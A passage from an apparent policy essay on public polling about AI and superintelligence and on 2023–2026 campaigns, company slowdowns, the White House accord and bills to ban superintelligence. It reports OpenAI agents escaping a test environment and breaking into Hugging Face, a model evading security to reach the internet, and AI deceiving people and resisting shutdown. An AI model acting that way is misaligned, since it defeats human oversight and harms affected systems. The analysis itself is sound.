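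### Advocacy groups and independent pollsters

Some of these polls come from organisations with a cause. According to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), the AI Policy Institute launched to understand public opinion and to advocate for responsible AI policies. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and Data for Progress is sympathetic to politicians like Sanders.

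Such sponsors have sometimes reported more opposition to AI than independent pollsters have, as one might expect. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute reported from a YouGov survey that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow down AI development and use. A Humanist Perspectives article on surveys from the same year puts the share who thought the pace too fast at about 49 per cent.

By 2026 the gap had mostly closed. The AI Policy Institute found 78 per cent support for mandatory standards, lower than the 86 per cent Quinnipiac found for a similar idea, and its 21 per cent for a ban is the lowest figure in the table. A sponsor seems to have more influence over which questions its pollster asks and which answers it puts in the headline. The institute described its standards option as preventing AI from evading human control or helping to create biological weapons. Fewer voters might have supported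 standards described more vaguely.

A survey's explanations can also influence the answers. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warned of extreme risks. It also said the benefits could be enormous and listed some of them. Few people could answer a question about superintelligence without some explanation, but one with a slower timeline might have produced a figure other than 30 per cent.

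The institute's summary also suggests that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. In the poll, 72 per cent of those with high knowledge scores opposed superhuman AI or wanted it only once proved safe, compared with 49 per cent of those with low scores. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, which are two of the main reasons for alarm. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favourable to AI development than average. So the poll does not show whether learning about AI in general makes people more cautious.

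A more neutral survey from 2023 shows how much a sponsor's choice of subject matters. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 70 per cent of American adults wanted a regulator for AI similar to the one for food and drugs. It also found that 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Campaigners and technology companies could each have published an accurate result that suited them.

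### Costs, benefits and a foreign rival

CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey in which majorities in both parties favoured five proposals for regulating AI that were under consideration in Congress. They did so even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation. This matters because people often stop supporting a policy when they learn its drawbacks.

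Lost innovation is abstract, but in practice a refusal to build AI+ might mean lower share prices, fewer jobs in construction and a longer wait for new medicines. Bryson Gillette found that 83 per cent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 58 per cent considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Many people who want restraint therefore also want the benefits they would be giving up, and they did not have to choose between a ban and an earlier cure in any of these polls.

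Mentioning China does not seem to produce a majority for rapid AI development. In one Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. To measure how much mentioning China affects the answers, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample the same question without mentioning it. Careful development is also compatible with winning a race, so the result is weaker evidence that the public would refuse to build superintelligence.

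Other answers suggest that rivalry does matter to people. Bryson Gillette found that 59 per cent considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 64 per cent wanted it developed only once proved safe, or never, at least 23 per cent must have held both views. They may be like players in an assurance game, who would gladly abstain if the other side did. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, and about 8 in 10 thought the same of keeping AI under human control.

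A lasting refusal would need international agreement. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55 per cent supported coordinating with allies on safety standards and 26 per cent opposed it. Most of the institute's domestic measures had much more support. An agreement with China might well be less popular than one with allies.

### Opinion in other countries

Nearly all of this evidence is American, but people in Australia, which has no leading AI developer, feel much the same about the pace of AI. Minderoo (2026), a philanthropic foundation, surveyed 2,010 Australian adults in January and found that 66 per cent of women and 59 per cent of men thought AI was being introduced too fast.

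China matters far more, because several of the companies near the frontier are based there. In international surveys, people in China and India have generally been more optimistic about AI than Americans or Western Europeans. But those surveys mostly concern products and services, and someone who likes a translation app may not want superintelligence. European opinion appears closer to American opinion, but Europe's governments have less direct control over the leading developers.

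Even if most Chinese citizens opposed superintelligence, they could not vote out a government that wanted it. American public opinion could therefore change American policy without doing much to reassure the US government about what China would do.

There is also little sign that AI is a leading concern worldwide. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), adults in 107 countries and areas most often named the economy, work, governance and safety as their country's most pressing problem.

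### How opinion has changed since 2023

Some of the public's worry about AI predates ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* cites a 2023 Monmouth University poll in which 55 per cent thought AI could eventually pose an existential threat, up from 44 per cent in 2015, years before ChatGPT was released.

The share of people who think AI is moving too fast appears to have risen from about half in 2023 to nearly two-thirds in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent held this view in February, while 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow and 16 per cent were not sure. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57 per cent in March, among 6,594 people, and YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May. The size of the rise is uncertain because these last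 two polls, taken within two months of each other, differ by 14 points, about as much as the apparent rise itself.

A repeated question is better evidence. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 55 per cent by March 2026. In September 2026, after the heads of leading companies had publicly called for a slowdown, it was 53 per cent. The warnings evidently did not change this opinion much, either because people had already made up their minds or because they did not connect the fate of humanity with their daily lives.

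In a survey series by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, by contrast, attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Together with Quinnipiac's figures, this suggests that the public turned against AI mostly within the past two years, rather than growing steadily more hostile since 2023.

Two polls found opposite age patterns in concern about AI, so it is hard to predict from them how opinion will change as younger people replace older ones. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI development than those aged 60 or over. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

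### Jobs, data centres and survival

People have several reasons for disliking AI, and some of them would support a refusal to build superintelligence better than others. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April in which 63 per cent thought AI hurt privacy and 56 per cent thought it hurt job creation. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Axios notes that research suggests the true share is smaller, but people's beliefs about job losses still influence their votes.

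Fear for jobs could turn people against AI+, which would threaten far more jobs than present systems do. It could also lead them to ask for a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income (regular payments to everyone), which Jain reports voters would support if AI caused widespread harm. A government that offered either might remove much of the opposition without slowing AI.

People feel strongly about data centres because they can see them. In March 2026, 65 per cent of respondents in a Quinnipiac poll opposed one in their own community. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that the opponents' main reasons were electricity costs, cited by 72 per cent, and water use, cited by 64 per cent. By November, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) had reported a different poll in which 72 per cent were opposed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026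 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of people who voted that month opposed local data centres.

Local opposition to data centres could slow AI+ by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, though a developer turned away by one town can try the next county. Residents who reject a data centre to protect their water supply aren't expressing an opinion about superintelligence, and cheaper electricity might win them over. But some of the opposition is apparently about AI itself, or about companies doing as they please. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with AI safety rules and help for displaced workers, neither of which would lower electricity bills.

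Fear for human survival would be people's most durable reason to refuse AI+, since neither money nor cheaper electricity would relieve it. About as many people in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important to keep AI under human control as to protect workers. But survival seems to matter very little when people choose which issues to vote on.

### How much voters care

In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. The poll asked voters for their two most important issues, and 6 per cent included AI. Of all voters, 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI out, while about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and included it. So roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else.

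Few people who truly expected extinction would rank grocery prices above it. Jain suggests that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some may also have been expressing a general dislike of AI when they called extinction likely.

Others may think they can do nothing. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 67 per cent expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 23 per cent expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. People with high knowledge scores were more opposed to superhuman AI than average, but also more likely to expect it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he feared for his job and recalled the film *The Terminator*, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Someone who feels this way has little reason to vote based on candidates' views on AI.

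In the November 2026 midterm elections, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves at most about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including AI.

Some polls do suggest that voters see AI as an important issue. In a Fox News poll from May, 40 per cent of voters thought it extremely urgent and 37 per cent very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Gizmodo reports that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in Blue Rose Research's polling. But voters can call many issues urgent without ranking them, and AI could matter more to them than climate change and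 still matter far less than the cost of living.

### What it means that people use AI

More than a billion people now use AI. Americans have adopted it quickly, even as their opinion of it has worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent that November. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults use chatbots daily, but that more Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one.

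Using AI does not imply consent to superintelligence. The largest group in the Public First poll agreed that AI was already "good enough", which someone might say because they like the present systems. Aguirre's proposal to keep tools and forgo AI+ would suit such people. Users want rules too. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 53 per cent of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week, and that 81 per cent think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a plan for AI regulation and job protection.

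But people may find a ban harder to support once it affects AI products they rely on. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 42 per cent of those who favoured developing superhuman AI under current conditions used AI daily, while 27 per cent of those who opposed it or wanted proof of safety had never used AI. Regular use might make people more favourable, or people who are already favourable might use AI more. Use and dislike of AI have recently grown together, so regular use cannot be making people much more favourable.

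Users' subscriptions help fund the next AI system, whatever those users think of superintelligence. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still pay for the latest model, because giving it up would be a loss to them and would not slow development.

### Broad but shallow, or hardening

Those who argue that public opinion is broad but shallow point to how easily it changes. Support for a ban drops by two-thirds when people are offered mandatory standards as an alternative, and hardly anyone votes on the issue, even among those who expect extinction. People are also gloomy about AI's pace but somewhat hopeful about its results. Blue Rose Research found that 44 per cent were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 per cent were pessimistic.

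Those who think public opinion is hardening can point to the 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's figures in one year, growing opposition to data centres and declining enthusiasm for AI among young adults. They can add that the parties have not yet divided over AI as sharply as over climate change. In the Public First poll, 58 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters favoured a pause, as did 44 per cent of Donald Trump's. But party differences may already be growing. In May, YouGov found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after President Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. The two polls used different questions, so this is only weak evidence of a growing divide, but voters often adopt their party leader's position.

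The polls provide much stronger evidence that dislike of AI has hardened than that the wish to prevent superintelligence has. No pollster has yet repeated the question about never developing superhuman AI often enough to show a trend. A solid majority of Americans would accept strong restraints on AI and probably welcome them, but far fewer demand that superintelligence never be built. Politicians would run little risk of angering voters whether they voted to restrict AI+ or did nothing.

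An accident caused by AI might quickly turn a vague preference into a decisive one. Jain compares AI with abortion, on which polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The accident would have to be serious enough to frighten people but still leave them able to act, and even then they might settle for mandatory standards.

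## What campaigns, companies and governments did from 2023 to 2026

Public unease can prevent AI+ only by changing what the capable actors want or what the law allows them to do. Since 2023, campaigners have tried to change both. By December 2026, the heads of four leading American companies had called for slower development and two of those companies had delayed some of their own work, but no government had banned anyone from building AI+.

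### The letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

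No leading laboratory agreed. Over the next six months, Google released PaLM 2 and announced that it was training its successor, Gemini, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI.

Yet most of this was within the letter's terms, because PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 were all weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI was the only company that had shown it could train a system at that level, and Altman said in April that it was not yet training the next one. The letter had not persuaded him; he thought it lacked technical detail about where to pause. Apart from Gemini, the world came fairly close to the requested pause, mainly because most laboratories were not yet able to break it. In Chalmers's terms they lacked the capacity, so their behaviour is not evidence that they were reluctant.

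Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the letter did propose that laboratories and independent experts use the time to develop shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit, which is close to what Amodei now recommends. His objection is more convincing about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

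### Campaigns for a treaty or a ban

Several groups formed to campaign for limits on advanced AI. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023. It organises protests and wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can make them safe. StopAI wants a permanent ban on AGI, and police have arrested its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. ControlAI, based in London, mostly tries to persuade legislators one at a time. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

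In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He asked its head, Demis Hassabis, to promise to hold back frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. A company that wanted everyone to stop would have lost little by making this promise, since it would have had to act only if its rivals did. Hassabis did not make the promise, though he endorsed a slowdown a year later.

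In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. They included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed.

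The statement asks for more than the 2023 letter in that its prohibition has no fixed end, and could last for centuries if scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe. But the prohibition is narrower than what the letter asked for. It applies only to superintelligence, so companies could go on training and selling better systems below that level. The statement is a petition and does not say who would judge whether there was a consensus or how the prohibition would be enforced, but a legislature would have to decide both.

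### From employees to chief executives

The next appeal came from 1,134 employees of AI laboratories, who asked the US government in July 2026 to build the means to pace development (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). A government could create this ability to slow down without having decided to use it.

That month OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by pausing parts of its work on frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep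 expanding at full speed for much longer. Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

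Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of other companies. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

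Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote, "Dario is right," as Brewster reported in *'Dario is right'* (2026). Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, but Musk made no commitment.

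All four endorsed a slowdown, a much weaker measure than a pause or a ban. Amodei specified that companies would keep training models and making technical progress. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also said pacing did not mean stopping. Martin explains the idea as adding enough drag to get the safeguards right in time. People who reason this way still want to reach AI+, but more slowly and safely.

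### What the companies delayed

Eight days later OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models altogether. One of them had got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz explains in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and OpenAI then resumed with its frontier training cut off from the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company has since said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it always meant to resume once it had fixed the problem.

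Anthropic allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to study its research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

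The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

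ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's appeal. The contrast is a little unfair, because much of the acceleration happened before September and was one of his reasons for writing. But METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The pace would probably keep rising unless the company or a government acted to slow it.

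On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. There had been no incident. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

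If Anthropic did nothing for six weeks and worked at twice its old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as it once would have made in 92 weeks. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would make 64 weeks' worth. The delay would cancel out the acceleration only if the new pace were below about 1.13 times the old one, which is close to the bottom of METR's range. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies to pretraining and leaves the rest of Anthropic's research running, so this calculation overstates the delay's effect.

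Amodei also announced an experimental rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. He calls this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The rule would hardly affect development at its present speed, but it would matter more as development got faster. If a company needs 180 days to produce each new model, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8 per cent longer. If AI cuts those 180 days to 30, the same wait adds 47 per cent. Even if a model could design its successor instantly, the wait would limit development to 26 generations a year. A fixed wait is therefore a sensible way to restrain an intelligence explosion, and many companies could adopt the same one. It would not rule out AI++, though, since 26 generations might be enough.

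### OpenAI's proposal for a moving limit

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

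Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. This is among the strongest statements of reluctance any capable actor has made, but it only ranks two outcomes. A company can sincerely prefer no superintelligence to an uncontrolled one and still build one if it expects to keep control. Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

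OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. The score is hard to exaggerate and easy to compare if everyone uses the same text and divides it up the same way. But further training can make a model a better programmer or a more independent agent without improving its text predictions, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the changes that most worry people.

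Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Under the proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if someone independent decides when a limit may rise, but it may well prove accurate if the companies decide for themselves.

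Reluctance also varies within the companies. Lotz mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, though Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the report.

### Whether the calls are self-serving

David Sacks urged the executives to stop presenting their slowdown as "purely altruistic". He suspects, as Chinese commentators do, that the leading companies want to protect their position. Amodei's September essay gives that suspicion some support, because he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company that honestly feared AI+ and was unwilling to stop alone would also want coordinated pacing.

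The New York legislator Alex Bores suggested lobbying as a better test, observing that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. If the companies mean what they say, they should lobby for particular bills that would slow them down, including ones they did not write.

Other critics complain that the companies have done too little. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Landymore (2026) remarked sarcastically in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it.

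The companies reply by pointing to what they have given up through restraint. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it has now moved technical staff into safety work and delayed a model. He also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, whereas a company trying to avoid regulation would usually prefer a single weak national rule.

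Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and they rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter. Still, the rise makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice. It also counts against the idea that investors will always punish restraint, which the fall in AI shares after the September appeals had seemed to support.

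Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception after such a public promise. Evaluators inside the company could find out what the computers were doing, but METR's experience suggests that Anthropic might not let them publish all the details.

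Chalmers's argument depends less on why a company stops building AI+ than on whether it stops and for how long. A company that stops in order to hurt its competitors will start again as soon as stopping no longer helps, so selfish restraint is unlikely to last long enough to defeat the argument.

### The White House and the courts

The Trump administration opposed a slowdown from the start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not. On 13 September Trump told reporters that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen.

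He was willing to accept voluntary measures, and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

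The accord goes further than the September endorsements in that it includes Meta and sets dates. But a company could meet both deadlines and still develop AI+ as fast as possible. The accord would help a refusal mainly indirectly, because auditors who know how each company works would make a later speed limit much easier to enforce.

American competition law may prevent the companies from agreeing on anything stronger. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. On 18 September subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). On this theory, customers are paying for products that improve more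 slowly than they would if the companies were competing.

The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, similar behavior by competitors is not enough, and several executives who praised the same essay may have reached their opinions separately. But if a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The companies' fear of the law is therefore reasonable, although it also gives any company that would rather not slow down an excuse not to.

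A company can still legally slow down by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and Congress can order all companies to slow down. But a private agreement to slow down among the few companies able to build AI+ would be risky under antitrust law. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

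### Bills in Congress and the November elections

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It comes closer to a defeater than any other proposal put before Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the field. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. If so, it would be much harder to pass, but easier to enforce because companies would have less room to approach the forbidden level.

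In November Casar described a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Representative Ro Khanna of California had called in September for a full pause on self-improving AI, and Amodei's outline for legislation also includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

A ban on machines that design better machines is a good way to interrupt the singularity argument, because Chalmers's third premise relies on such machines. People would then have to do the designing, and superintelligence might take decades longer or prove too hard. But they could still build AI+ and even AI++ themselves, so the ban would remove only the fastest route.

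Legislators would also have to define self-improvement. If METR is right, AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A ban on using AI to develop AI would forbid what the leading companies now do every day. If the law banned only development with no human involvement, it would affect almost none of their current work, and a company could try to avoid the ban by having an employee approve each step.

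The elections of 3 November improved the prospects of such bills. On 5 November ABC News projected that Democrats would control the Senate with at least 54 of its 100 seats, a gain of seven. Two seats were still undecided. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had demanded immediate action on AI, though Democrats are not united behind a ban. Not all Republicans oppose regulation. Speaker Mike Johnson called for a meeting with industry leaders to agree on safeguards, but warned against haste.

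Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, so at least eleven Republicans would have to join even if Democrats won both undecided seats. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which would take at least four Republicans. A ban therefore needs either Trump to change his mind or much more Republican support. The election result is also poor evidence that voters had asked for a ban, since few chose candidates because of AI.

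State legislatures have acted sooner. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law is binding, but it doesn't restrict what developers can build.

### Proposals outside the United States

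The European Union has gone furthest in binding legislation. Its AI Act, which took effect in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and lets the European Commission have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. The Commission could keep AI+ off that market, but an American company could still build it in the United States and use it there for research.

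Labour came to power in Britain in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Parliamentarians who support ControlAI's campaign can press the government to keep its promise. Even if they succeed, the law could directly restrain Google DeepMind's work in London but not its parent company's work in California.

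China's government has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation but does not appear to have proposed any halt to the development of AI+. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman called in September for a compact between the US and Chinese governments. Neither government has accepted one. Altman also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

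At the United Nations in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and scientists asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that no country would permit. With less than a month left, no such agreement is in sight. The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, but neither has the power to stop a developer.

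### Forecasts and the time available

Any forecast of a pause depends on what the forecaster counts as one. A single company has already had an interruption of a few weeks, but no law stops every American developer from training more powerful systems, and a treaty that includes China is even further off. Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of a legal delay of more than ten years, and it is too early to say whether he was right.

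Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote "AI 2040" with many others and has discussed it in an interview with Lawfare. It is a roadmap for delaying superintelligence, which they offer as a recommendation. They describe in detail how their policies might play out between the United States and China, in order to find the weak points. A scenario like this can show that a long delay is possible without showing that it is likely.

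Legislators may have less time than they are used to. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, twice the fastest rate of progress it sustained before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It may well not compound, since limited computing power or the need for slow experiments could hold it back. But if she is even roughly right, a law that Congress debates throughout 2027 could come too late to prevent the first AI+.

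### Failure to bind, or progress towards law

No appeal since 2023 has led to a binding halt. The record can be read as a series of failures or as fairly rapid progress, from a petition by outsiders to delays at two leading companies and a bill in Congress.

| Date | Measure | What it asked for or did | Whom it restrained | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter | Pause of at least six months | Nobody | Public reluctance |
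| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban until conditions are met | Nobody | Public reluctance |
| July 2026 | Employees' letter | Means to slow down | Nobody | Reluctance among staff of capable actors |
| 12 September 2026 | Endorsements of Amodei's essay | Slowdown | Nobody | Reluctance among capable actors, in words |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI's pause | Eleven days without frontier training | OpenAI | Reluctance among capable actors, in practice |
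| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause and ban | Nobody yet | Draft of a binding decision |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Safety teams and auditors | Nobody, as to building | Voluntary oversight |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks without pretraining a new model | Anthropic | Reluctance among capable actors, in practice |

Almost everything after the first two rows happened within five months. Neither the first three years nor these last five months are long enough to forecast from reliably. Someone judging by the earlier period would have expected much less from the companies, and someone judging by the later one might expect a law soon.

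More powerful people also made weaker requests. Outsiders asked for a pause and then a ban, employees asked for the means to slow down, and chief executives asked for a slowdown. The 2023 letter asked all the laboratories to stop together for at least 26 weeks, but OpenAI stopped frontier training for less than two weeks, and Anthropic has postponed one stage of its work for six. These delays did not happen at the same time, so each company could expect the other to keep working.

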